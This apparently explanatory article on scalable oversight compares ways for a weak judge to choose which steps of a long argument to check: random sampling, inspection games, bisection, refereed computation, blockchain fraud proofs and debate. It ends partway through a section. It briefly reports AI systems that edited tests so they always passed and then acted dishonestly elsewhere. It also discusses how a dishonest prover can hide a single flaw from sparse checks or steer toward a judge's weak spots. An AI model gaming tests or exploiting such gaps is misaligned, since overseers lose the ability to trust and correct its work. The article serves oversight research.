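# Choosing which step of an argument to check when the flaw cannot be found

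## The judge's problem: many steps, few checks

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems whose work people cannot review in full. A recurring problem is that a judge (a person, or an AI system weaker than the one under review) must accept or reject a long argument after inspecting only a few of its steps, so the judge needs a way to choose which ones to inspect. Researchers have proposed several methods, which differ considerably in the resources they require and in how they fail, especially when an argument is obfuscated, meaning that both sides know it contains an error but neither can feasibly find it.

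*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science and hands over a paper with its code. The agent made many decisions that could reasonably have gone differently, and it was supposed to follow requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, it should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. If it did, a reader of the finished paper may see only the one striking subgroup. To rule this out, a reviewer would have to go back through the code and the records of each run, and this is one of many suspicions to check, perhaps in a single afternoon.

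The shortage of checks is already measurable in software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that lines of code per change at Meta rose by 105.9% in a year and changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record, covering 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase, which a colleague normally reviews before they go in) at one software company. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the pool of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human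 reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weaker evidence about hidden errors, because a company undoes a change only after somebody notices the problem.

### Arguments as trees

Theorists picture a long argument as a tree with the disputed claim at the top. The party defending that claim, called the prover (Alice in several papers), splits it into subclaims and keeps splitting those until each is small enough for the judge to settle directly. These final claims are the leaf steps. If each split produces q subclaims (the tree's width) and there are d levels of splitting (its depth), the tree has q^d leaves.

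With q = 9 and d = 4, the claim "this study's conclusion holds" splits into nine subclaims, such as that the data come from the paper's stated source, that the sample is large enough, and that the statistical model suits the data. Each subclaim rests on nine more, which makes 81 at the second level, 729 at the third, and 9^4 = 6,561 leaf steps at the fourth. One leaf might be "this line of code removes duplicate records and nothing else". At one minute per leaf, the judge would need 109 hours, close to fourteen working days, to check them all. In half an hour, the judge could check 30 leaves, less than half a percent of the total.

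In most of the procedures that theorists study, the prover splits a claim only when the discussion reaches it, so nobody has to write out the whole tree in advance. To follow one line from the top to a single leaf, the prover makes four splits and writes 36 subclaims, leaving the other 7,344 unwritten.

A split also needs an aggregation rule, which settles the claim above from the answers to the subclaims below. The obvious rule is "all must be true". Li and colleagues' social scientist might prefer another: a modelling assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it. The choice matters enormously to a judge with few checks. If every split in the example uses "all must be true", a single wrong leaf makes the claim above it false, and the next one up, and so on to the top. If every split uses "most must be true", and the prover has claimed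 that all the leaves hold, then at least five of nine subclaims must fail at every level to overturn the conclusion. That takes no fewer than 5^4 = 625 wrong leaves. (Papers measure how easily a few wrong subclaims can overturn a conclusion with a number called sensitivity, written ρ.)

A crux is a wrong step that the conclusion depends on. Many errors are not cruxes. For example, a mistyped page number in the study's bibliography doesn't affect the conclusion, and a judge who uses a check on it learns only that the agent made a typo.

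This works only if the judge can see that a split is legitimate, meaning that true answers to the nine subclaims would settle the claim above them. Otherwise the prover could leave out the tenth subclaim, the false one, and every leaf in the tree would pass inspection. Li and colleagues handle this by having everyone agree on a simple aggregation rule at the start. A prover who offers a split that the rule does not accept loses immediately.

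### Judging a step, knowing of an error, finding it

Imagine a shop whose bookkeeper entered 6,561 receipts over the year. Anyone can check one entry against its receipt in a few seconds. Anyone can also compare the ledger's total with the closing bank balance in a minute, and this year the two differ by £40, so at least one entry is wrong. The difference could come from one slip or from several that partly cancel, and the totals don't show which entries are wrong. Unless the bookkeeper gets lucky, finding the mistake means going through the receipts.

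Being good at one of these three tasks is little evidence of being good at the others, though people often confuse them. A judge who has correctly confirmed thirty entries still has almost no idea whether the ledger is right. The owner who has seen the bank balance knows that the ledger is wrong but cannot name a single bad entry. Only finding the error accomplishes the other two tasks as well, because showing the bad entry beside its receipt proves that an error exists and lets any judge confirm it. Similarly, a failing test proves that code has a bug but may not help much in finding which line to change.

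The ledger would be much easier to search if the bank had sent monthly balances. The bookkeeper could then see in which month the two records start to differ and search only that month. Weekly balances would narrow the search further. In an argument tree, the same help would come from someone who can tell which of nine subclaims is false. With such a person at every level, the judge could get from the top of the tree to a bad leaf in four choices. If no one can make those choices, the judge has to search all 6,561 leaves.

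### Three ways to spend few checks

The simplest method is spot-checking, in which the judge examines some of the steps, usually chosen at random. Bodkin and colleagues want AI companies to adopt a version in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research work and questions the people responsible, who must explain it without AI assistance. If they cannot, they stop developing it until they can. The auditor samples people's understanding rather than the steps of an argument, but the hope, as in tax inspection, is that staff who may be questioned about any piece of work have a reason to understand all of it.

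In an interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science, the judge does more than sample steps. The judge, called the verifier, has little computing power and questions an untrusted prover who has a great deal. Each question can depend on the previous answers, and the verifier chooses the questions so that a prover who started with a lie will very probably run into a contradiction.

Debate adds a second powerful party, often called Bob, who looks for errors in the prover's argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train AI systems. Two systems take turns making short statements, a human decides which one gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of such a debate over a large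 pull request. The reviewing AI claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The AI that wrote the code traces the function on that input to show that the value is right. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, a call to a software library, and disputes what the library does there. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the production system runs a different version. The human can then decide the debate by looking up one thing, without having understood the pull request.

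The judge sees only one path through the tree and uses it to assess the whole tree. This is reasonable only if both sides chose well which branches to follow. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on a vast tree of possible games, but a single game between two strong players is still evidence about which move is best.

Debate and interactive proof are closer than the description suggests. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that if the honest opponent in a debate needs only modest computation, the debate reduces to an exchange with a single prover, with the same guarantees. Roughly, this is because the judge can run the opponent's method directly.

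These procedures matter most in training. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding output that a judge approves, so when a judge approves a flawed argument, training strengthens whatever produced the flaw. Li and colleagues point to systems that, in slightly misconfigured programming exercises, learned to edit the tests so that they always passed. Some of these systems went on to behave dishonestly in settings that had nothing to do with code. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan for advanced AI, assumes that supervision gets harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. The plan therefore includes "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people to judge AI, in its first line of defence against systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent. Bodkin and colleagues, however, found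 no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### What counts as feasible

The limit on how many checks the judge can make is separate from the limit on how much computation the prover and the opponent can use. Complexity theory provides the terms for describing the second limit.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, n. For an input of length 100, a method that takes n^2 steps needs 10,000 steps. A method that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30, which would take some 40,000 years on a machine performing a billion billion steps a second. A problem is called computationally intractable when no known method for solving it stays feasible as the input grows, though usually no one has proved that such a method can't exist.

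By this standard, 6,561 leaves is a small number. That is too many for a person to check, but a computer that could settle leaves by itself would finish in moments. However, each further level multiplies the number of leaves by nine, so a tree with twenty levels has about 12 billion billion. A subclaim halfway up a tree can also be intractable in itself, whatever the tree's size.

Irving and colleagues used three classes of problem to explain what debate might add. P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time method can answer, and a judge who must answer alone is limited to the analogue of P. NP contains the yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a proof that such a method can check, even if finding the proof is hard. A judge who checks an AI's answer and supporting evidence can reach NP. PSPACE contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however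 long it takes. A judge can reach PSPACE with two debaters of unlimited computing power and as many rounds as needed, up to a polynomial number. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy and did not expect trainable AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

### The judge as a black box, and what a guarantee means

Theorists need a mathematical model of the human judge to prove anything about such procedures. They use a human-judgement oracle, which takes one question at a time and answers yes or no in a single step. Everyone may question it, but no one may see how it reaches its answers. In the running example, checking each leaf takes one question.

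Modelling the judge as an oracle is realistic in one respect, since nobody can write out the code behind a person's sense that a statistical assumption is reasonable. But it idealizes the judge, because an oracle gives the same answer every time and its answers are taken as true in the proofs. A real judge who errs on one leaf in a thousand would misjudge six or seven of the 6,561, and a clever debater who knew the judge's weak spots could steer the argument towards them. The theorems guarantee only that the verdict at the top will agree with the judge's own verdicts at the bottom, so mistakes at the bottom can make the top verdict wrong too.

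The promise combines two properties. A procedure is complete if an honest prover with a true claim convinces the judge, whatever the opponent does. It is sound if a false claim fails whatever the prover does, provided the opponent plays honestly. Spot-checking has no opponent, so there the condition is that the judge follows the rules. A procedure needs both properties, because a judge who accepts every claim satisfies completeness and one who rejects every claim satisfies soundness.

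The guarantees differ between procedures. Li and colleagues prove soundness for each individual question, with overwhelming probability once the procedure has run enough times. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove it on average over a set of questions, so the prover may still convince the judge of a false claim on a few of them. Completeness can also be conditional, and some procedures reject true claims when the only available arguments for them are too sensitive.

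Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the judge can reach the right verdict by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so squaring the length only doubles the reading. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error they need to point out, and real systems can't always do that.

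To assess a way of choosing a step, we have to ask who chooses, by what rule, and what the chooser must be able to compute. A judge who picks a leaf at random needs to compute nothing, but if one leaf in 6,561 is bad, the judge will almost certainly miss it. An opponent who knows which leaf is bad can win with a single check, but someone has to find that leaf first.

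## Checking steps at random

The judge picks some leaf steps at random, checks each one, and rejects the argument if any is wrong. The judge doesn't need to understand the argument as a whole. A dishonest prover also gains nothing by hiding the error in an uninteresting part of the tree, because every leaf is equally likely to be picked.

Suppose the argument has N steps and f of them are wrong. One random check misses the errors with probability 1 − f/N, so k checks all miss them with probability about (1 − f/N)^k. This is approximate because it assumes the judge may check the same step twice, which hardly matters when k is small compared with N. If only one step is wrong and the judge never repeats a check, the chance of catching it is exactly k/N.

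In the running example, 100 random checks have about a 1.5% chance of catching the one wrong leaf among 6,561. A 95% chance of catching it takes about 6,233 checks, or 104 of the 109 hours needed to check every leaf. If 1% of the leaves are wrong, the judge needs only about 299 checks, or five hours, for a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the number would be the same for a tree of six million leaves. The number of checks needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the share of wrong steps.

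### Fragile arguments and redundant ones

When all the subclaims must be true, a prover who wants to deceive needs only one wrong leaf, and thirty random checks have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it. In the majority tree, where most subclaims must be true at every split, a false conclusion needs at least 625 wrong leaves, nearly 10% of the total. Thirty random checks then have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

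A majority rule doesn't guarantee this, because the margin matters too. In an example from Li and colleagues, the prover claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption. If at most half actually do, at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those listed as support, must be falsely listed. Each random check of a listed paper has at least a one in four chance of exposing the lie, and eleven checks raise that chance above 95%. But if the prover claims 50 supporting papers out of 99, one false listing is enough to flip the majority, and the judge has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

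Redundancy has a price: a wrong leaf no longer proves that the conclusion is false. If 60 leaves in the majority tree are wrong, the conclusion is safe, yet a judge who makes 30 checks and rejects at the first error will throw the argument out about 24% of the time. A more careful judge would estimate the share of wrong leaves, which takes a larger sample. (Drawing leaves according to how much the conclusion depends on them can save checks in lopsided arguments, and some encodings rewrite a fragile argument so that any error spreads over many steps.)

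The same fragility appears when the judge has a degree of confidence in each step instead of a verdict. Suppose the judge is 99.9% sure of every leaf, the doubts are independent, and all the leaves must hold. Confidence in the whole argument is then 0.999^6,561, or about 0.14%. For 95% confidence in the whole, each leaf could have only about a 1 in 128,000 chance of being wrong. Assuming independence makes these figures pessimistic. If one misunderstanding would spoil hundreds of leaves together, the chance that all the leaves hold is higher than the product, and a random check is more likely to find an error when there is one.

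The problem occurs in practice with much smaller trees. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Some of the honest arguments had around 30 steps with less than half the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. They concluded that unless debaters can reliably find flaws, a judge should trust an argument only if a random search could find its flaws, either because the argument is small or because it stays correct unless many steps fail.

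### A judge who sometimes errs

All of these figures depend on the judge recognising a wrong leaf on sight. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, uses the term "non-sampling risk" for the chance that an auditor reaches a wrong conclusion for a reason other than an unlucky sample. The judge can make two kinds of mistake like this.

The first mistake is to pass a wrong leaf. If the judge overlooks one wrong leaf in ten, the chance that a check exposes an error falls by a tenth, and the 1% case needs 332 checks instead of 299, a modest increase. If only one leaf is wrong, however, the same judge could check all 6,561 leaves once and still have only a 90% chance of catching it.

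The second mistake, faulting a leaf that is right, does more damage in long arguments. A judge who does this once in a thousand leaves has about a 3% chance of wrongly rejecting a flawless argument after 30 checks, and a 26% chance after 299. After 6,233 checks, the judge accepts the flawless argument only about one time in 500. If one leaf really is wrong and the judge checks the whole tree, the leaves the judge faults will probably include several that are right. Checking each faulted leaf again helps if the first mistake was a lapse of attention, but not if the leaf's wording misleads the judge in the same way each time.

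### Random checks as a deterrent

So far, the wrong leaf has been like a faulty bolt in a crate, a defect that nobody chose to introduce. Even so, sampling can lead suppliers to improve their processes when customers send back batches that fail, as *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a text on industrial quality control, notes. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes quality control from inspection games, in which the other side decides whether to break a rule and takes the inspector's methods into account. Game theorists developed these models in the 1960s for arms control, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, accounting and environmental surveillance.

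A violation is worthwhile only if the probability of being caught is below the gain divided by the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies this to ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the threshold is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, checking one passenger in twenty would be enough. Avenhaus found that Munich's actual figures roughly met the condition. The city treasurer nevertheless complained that fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors. Avenhaus attributed this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors in time, and a judge whose habits are known can be evaded in a similar way.

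For the argument with one wrong leaf, 100 random checks deter a prover only if the penalty is more than about 66 times what the false argument would earn. With 30 checks, it has to be more than about 219 times. The game in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) adds the chance that an inspector checks a violator but misses the violation. If the judge likewise recognises only half of the wrong leaves it checks, the penalty has to double.

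When inspectors also act in their own interest, heavier penalties may not reduce violations. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) set out the standard result in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. Inspecting has a cost and catching a violator earns a reward, so inspectors inspect only if violations are common enough. The violation rate settles at the inspection cost divided by the reward, whatever the penalty, and a higher penalty only leads inspectors to inspect less. Ishikawa and Fontanari then simulated finite populations whose members copy more successful peers, and found that high penalties did suppress crime. The effect disappeared when inspectors were very rare compared with citizens, which is closer to the judge's situation.

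An inspector can also escape the paradox by committing in advance to a random schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a result by the mathematician Michael Maschler, in which a verifiable device such as a roulette wheel decides when the inspector inspects. If there are two periods, one inspection, and a penalty as large as the gain from a violation, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability one third, and otherwise in the second. The other side then has nothing to gain by violating in the first period, and complies. But if the inspection happens in the first period, the other side sees that none are left and violates freely in the second. A judge can prevent this by randomly drawing the leaves to check only after the prover has committed to the answers, and by keeping the number of remaining checks secret.

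False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honest behaviour too. In Avenhaus's model, the possibility of false alarms means the inspected party will sometimes break the rules unless the inspector credibly announces beforehand how strict the tests will be.

Field evidence partly supports the theory. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied road projects in 608 Indonesian villages, where the normal chance of a government audit was about 4%. Olken told a random selection of villages that auditors would certainly come. Missing spending there fell by about eight percentage points, but almost 20% of spending was still unaccounted for. The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom found evidence that would prove theft. Checking a leaf such as "this line removes duplicate records" can give stronger proof than those audits did, but checking "the sample is large enough" may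 not.

People may not do the calculation at all. *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which Uruguay's tax authority sent letters to 20,440 firms. Firms whose letters included the odds of an audit and the size of the penalty paid about 7% more tax in the following year than firms that received a plain letter. The effect was no different whether the stated odds were 8%, 10% or 15%. In a separate group, firms facing a 50% chance of an audit responded no more than firms facing 25%. The researchers suggest that mentioning audits frightens people, who then neglect the probability. But Doerrenberg, Pfrang and Schmitz (2024) found that such neglect played only a minor role in an experiment with payroll taxes in Bulgaria. If the Uruguayan result is more typical, rare checks may deter people better than the theory predicts, but this would be a poor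 reason to expect the same from an AI system.

### Why rare catches make a weak training signal

A firm can change its behavior because it might be audited, even if the audit never happens. Training by reward depends on penalties that actually occur, so a small chance of catching a flaw is much less useful there.

In a debate, the judge's random check is usually a random descent, in which the opponent picks one of the nine subclaims at random at each split. If all subclaims must be true and one leaf is wrong, the opponent has to pick the branch containing the flaw four times in a row, which has probability (1/9)^4, or 1 in 6,561. In general, with q subclaims per split and d splits, the chance is 1/q^d. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training would therefore take about q^d debates, on average, to expose the flaw once. For a 95% chance of exposing it at least once, the developers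 of the example system would need nearly 20,000 debates. In every debate that misses the flaw, the false argument receives the same reward as a true one would.

A developer could multiply the penalty by 6,561, so that the system would not gain from the false argument on average. But the first penalty would still take just as long to arrive, and that one debate would then outweigh thousands of others.

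Random checking works even less well when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge gets one leaf in a thousand wrong, in either direction. An honest prover then loses 10 debates in every 10,000, and a prover with one wrong leaf loses between 11 and 12. Almost all of the dishonest prover's losses are for leaves that were right. In the majority tree, by contrast, the descent through a false argument ends on a wrong leaf with probability at least (5/9)^4, so the judge first catches the prover within ten or eleven debates on average.

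### When a clean sample means little

The judge can often tell before starting that random checks won't be enough. The judge first uses the aggregation rule and the prover's claimed answers to work out the smallest number of wrong leaves that could overturn the conclusion. Dividing three by that number's share of all the leaves gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong leaf when only that minimum number are wrong. If the judge can't make that many checks, finding no errors will be very weak evidence that the conclusion is true.

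NAPPO, the North American Plant Protection Organization, gives inspectors of plant shipments the same warning: a sample can't prove that a pest is absent, only that infestation is below some level, with some confidence. Thirty randomly chosen leaves of an argument tree, all found correct, show with 95% confidence that no more than about 9.5% of the tree's leaves are wrong. That is just enough for the majority tree. In the "all must be true" tree, there could still be about 620 errors, and one is enough to make the conclusion false. A judge who initially thought there was a 50% chance that this tree contained exactly one wrong leaf, and otherwise none, should lower the probability of an error only to 49.6% after finding 100 correct leaves.

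Sometimes the judge also has evidence from outside the argument, like the shopkeeper whose ledger disagrees with the bank. If that evidence is sound, the shopkeeper should not trust the total again until nearly every entry has been checked and found correct. Each correct entry only makes it more likely that the errors are few, and therefore harder to find by checking more entries at random.

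## Having an opponent point to the flaw

A judge who can make only a few checks does far better when someone else has already searched for the flaw. This works best in disputes over ordinary computation, where no step is a matter of opinion. Suppose the shop owner hires a second bookkeeper, who enters the same 6,561 receipts and gets a different total. The owner doesn't know whom to believe and has no time to go through the receipts. But both bookkeepers started from the same opening balance, and each can look up the running total after any receipt.

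The owner asks both bookkeepers for the running total after receipt 3,280. If the figures differ, the owner keeps the first half of the receipts, and otherwise the second. The bookkeepers agree on the starting total of that half and disagree on its final one, so the owner asks about its midpoint and repeats the process. The disputed stretch shrinks from 6,561 receipts to at most 3,281, then 1,641, then 821, and after 13 halvings it is a single receipt. The bookkeepers agree on the total before that receipt and disagree on the total after it, so at least one of them entered it wrongly, and the owner can find out who by doing one addition.

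With this procedure, called bisection, the owner made 13 comparisons and checked one receipt. With random checks, the owner would have needed to check 6,233 receipts for a 95% chance of finding a single bad entry.

Bisection also fits the argument tree. Irving and colleagues point out that a long sequential argument can become a shallow tree if the prover states what the first half concludes and the debaters choose which half to discuss. Thirteen such choices narrow the search about as much as four choices among nine subclaims.

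### Disputes between computers

*Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the idea of a weak verifier facing two or more provers, at least one of them honest, to work by Feige and others that began in the 1980s. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) applied it to cloud computing, where a client pays several servers to run the same program. If their results differ, the client acts as referee and bisects the run.

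For a program, the equivalent of the running total is the program's state, which is everything in its memory and registers at a given step. Whole states would be too much data for the client to handle, so the servers send fingerprints of them, computed with a collision-resistant hash function. Nobody can feasibly find two different states with the same fingerprint, so a server that has sent a fingerprint can't switch to a different state later. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for Windows programs, tested it on live cloud servers and found it practical.

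The client gets the right result as long as one server is honest, even if all the others collude. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) notes that if every server lies, the referee exposes all but one and accepts that server's wrong answer.

*Verde* adapts the method to training and running neural networks. The referee first finds the training step where two providers diverge, and then the single operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication. Redoing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. To limit storage, the providers save only some intermediate states and rerun the disputed stretch to fill in the rest. With 20 saved states at each level, they rerun less than 6% of the training.

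The alternative is a cryptographic proof from a single untrusted provider, which needs no honest rival. Arun and colleagues put the computation needed to produce one at 10,000 or more times that of running the program. Refereed delegation at least doubles the computation, because two providers must do the same work, but the total stayed below ten times that of running the program.

The method also requires honest parties to always get identical results. Computers round off decimals, so adding three numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Different graphics chips add in different orders, so two honest providers could end up in a dispute that neither deserves to lose. Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of operations, but it made a small Llama language model take around 60% longer. Human judgements have no such fix, which is a problem when the disputed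 steps are matters of opinion.

### A dispute system that guards money

Some blockchains settle disputes this way today. The Arbitrum network processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, because running them directly on Ethereum is expensive. It regularly posts a claim to Ethereum about the state of everyone's accounts. Redoing the work there would be too expensive, so Ethereum accepts a claim if nobody objects within 6.4 days. If somebody does object, according to Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD*, the two sides bisect their histories until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single instruction, and a program on Ethereum executes that instruction.

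According to Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a technical description of the same system, one claim can cover up to 2^26 blocks of transactions, about 67 million. Processing one block can take up to 2^42 machine instructions, which the system divides into 2^19 "big steps" of 2^23 instructions each. A dispute therefore needs at most 26 + 19 + 23 = 68 halvings to find one instruction among some 300 billion billion. The Arbitrum Foundation explains that the dispute has separate levels because recording the state after every instruction would take too many resources. The parties instead fill in the missing states only for the block in dispute.

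A party that stops answering loses when its time runs out. Each side also posts a bond, which is 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) for a claim about the main Arbitrum network and smaller at the lower levels of a dispute. Only honest parties get their bonds back. Most of the forfeited money goes to a common treasury, because large rewards for winning could tempt people to stage disputes with themselves.

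Optimism, a rival network, uses the same idea with up to 73 levels. Its *Fault Dispute Game* specifies that the parties first bisect the history of the network's states and then the instructions of one machine. Every move needs its own bond, and the bonds rise from 0.08 ether at the top level to 60 at the bottom. A dispute that reaches the bottom ties up about 691 ether, split roughly evenly between the sides. The honest side recovers its share but must have the money up front, which is why Arbitrum lets people pool their funds.

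The judge does very little work in both systems because the opponent does so much. But *Looking for Attention* (2025), a study of such networks, notes that at least one honest and diligent party must be watching and be motivated enough to start a dispute. If fraud is rare, watching earns little, as in an inspection game.

An honest opponent that is watching will always know where to point, because it has run the entire computation and can look up the correct state at every midpoint. It only has to compare its record with the other party's, without understanding why the other party went wrong. The total effort is about the same as doing the computation once.

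Many arguments have no correct record to compare against, so an opponent may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step to point to.

### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the debaters can compute anything and play perfectly. Under that assumption, they show that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE.

Their proof treats a debate as a chain of choices. Alice makes a move x₀, Bob replies with x₁, Alice answers with x₂, and so on, until the judge H reads the question q and all the moves and outputs 1 for yes or 0 for no. Alice can force a yes exactly when

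∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1,

that is, when there is an opening move such that for every reply there is a further move, and so on, that ends with a yes. A textbook theorem guarantees that every problem in PSPACE can take this form, with a polynomial number of moves and a fast judge.

The reason is bisection again. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m different states, so unless it loops forever, it finishes within 2^m steps. Alice claims that the program ends by answering yes, and names the state it is in halfway through. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice names the midpoint of that half. After m rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge can check, even though the whole computation may be exponentially long.

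Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Alice says how many primes are below 2^200 and how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob points again, and after 200 rounds the dispute is about whether one particular number is prime. The judge has to do some easy subtraction and one easy primality test.

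Bob's job is much harder. To choose the right half in the first round, he has to know how many primes that half contains. The fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers. Here that is about 10^30 steps, or some 40,000 years of computing. The theorem assumes that he can do this. It also covers only deterministic computations, in which every step has one correct outcome.

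Ordinary debates have a similar but less precise structure. In another of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debaters had to think of passports and know how long they take, but the judge didn't. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because abandoning a line of argument counts as losing. Without that rule, a debater could escape every objection by changing the subject, and the debate would never narrow to one point.

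### Writing out every step

If an honest debater can win only by brute-force search, the theorem is little help with real AI systems, because a liar with the same limited computing power might well win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) therefore requires that the honest debater can win with about as much work as it takes to solve the problem, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The paper calls this model doubly efficient because the honest debater and the judge must both work fast.

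Their basic procedure has three moves:

1. The prover carries out the task and writes down every step. Where a step calls for human judgement, the prover writes the answer it predicts a person would give.
2. The opponent names one step that is supposedly wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and redoes the step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is wrong, the opponent wins; otherwise the prover wins.

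In the running example, the prover writes out all 6,561 leaves and the opponent goes through them. The judge spends one minute on the leaf the opponent names, instead of 109 hours on the whole tree. If the prover is honest, the opponent has no wrong step to name, and the judge can test a false accusation with one check.

In general, if solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs on the order of T log T operations, where the extra factor comes from keeping track of positions in the record. The number of questions put to people stays constant as T grows. The judge's other work grows only with the logarithm of T and the length of a question.

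Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a bisection version, in which the prover names midpoints instead of handing over a full record. The judge's time in this version grows with the memory the computation uses, so the method suits tasks that need little memory.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same research, gives a historical example of the kind of flaw an opponent should catch. Robert Moses never held elected office in New York, but he drafted state laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. A random check of the text would probably have missed those phrases too, but an opponent who knew the law as well as Moses could have pointed them out.

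Training requires few human answers because the debaters only predict them, and only the one question that the judge asks goes to an actual person. With random descent, the opponent exposes a single wrong leaf about once in 6,561 debates. Here a competent opponent exposes it in every debate, so a dishonest prover always loses. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run the debate without a human and trust the prover's answer unless the opponent objects, so the reliability of that answer would depend on how good the opponent is.

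The prover can also propose its own plan. If asked whether caffeine helps students learn, it could first write a research plan, justify each part, and then carry out the plan. Finding a good plan may take luck or enormous effort, but the opponent only has to check the one the prover proposes. The guarantee holds if careful people with enough time could have verified the plan and its execution from the written record.

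That condition matters, and so does the judge's accuracy. Suppose the judge would wrongly fault six of the 6,561 leaves in a flawless argument. A single random check would seldom land on one of those six, but a hostile opponent who knows which they are can name one and win every time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can still work if the judge answers some set of questions wrongly.

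### When people disagree about a step

Reasonable people often disagree about a leaf such as "the sample is large enough". Brown-Cohen and colleagues handle this by giving each question a probability, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person would answer yes.

The prover now states that probability for each step instead of answering yes or no. The record can only continue from a yes or no, so the debaters draw one at random. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the record continues with a yes, and otherwise with a no. Neither debater can rig the draw, because the result is uniformly random as long as one of them chose honestly.

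The opponent can stop the process at any step where the stated probability is wrong. For example, the prover might leave a caffeine study out of its analysis and estimate that three-quarters of people would say the study has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent objects, the judge asks a sample of people whether it does. The prover wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and otherwise the opponent wins.

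Small errors in the probabilities can add up over a long record, so the theorem needs a further condition. If every probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times that amount. K is small when the final answer depends on an average over many people, and large when it depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, since one changed answer then reverses the result.

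An argument in which all the leaves must be true has the same weakness. Suppose everyone would say yes to all 6,561 leaves. If the probability of a yes then falls by 1 in 6,561 on each leaf, the chance of a yes on all of them drops from 100% to about 37%, so K is more than 4,000. The number of questions people must answer grows with K², so the method saves work only when K is far below the square root of the number of steps, which is 81 here.

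Even with a small K, the guarantee requires millions of answers from the judge. The published procedure has the judge take 192 × (150K)² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million for K = 1, because the check has to detect an error of 1 in 600 in the stated probability. That number would be the same for a trillion steps, but it is about 3,000 times the number of leaves in the example. Anyone using the method in practice would have to accept a looser check and a weaker guarantee. The honest side is also guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, and raising that to 99% takes about 130 repetitions, decided by majority.

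### How many bits the judge must read

Two years later, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used a finer measure of the judge's effort. The debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem is the smallest number of bits, counting both the input and the debate, that a judge must read to be sure of the right verdict.

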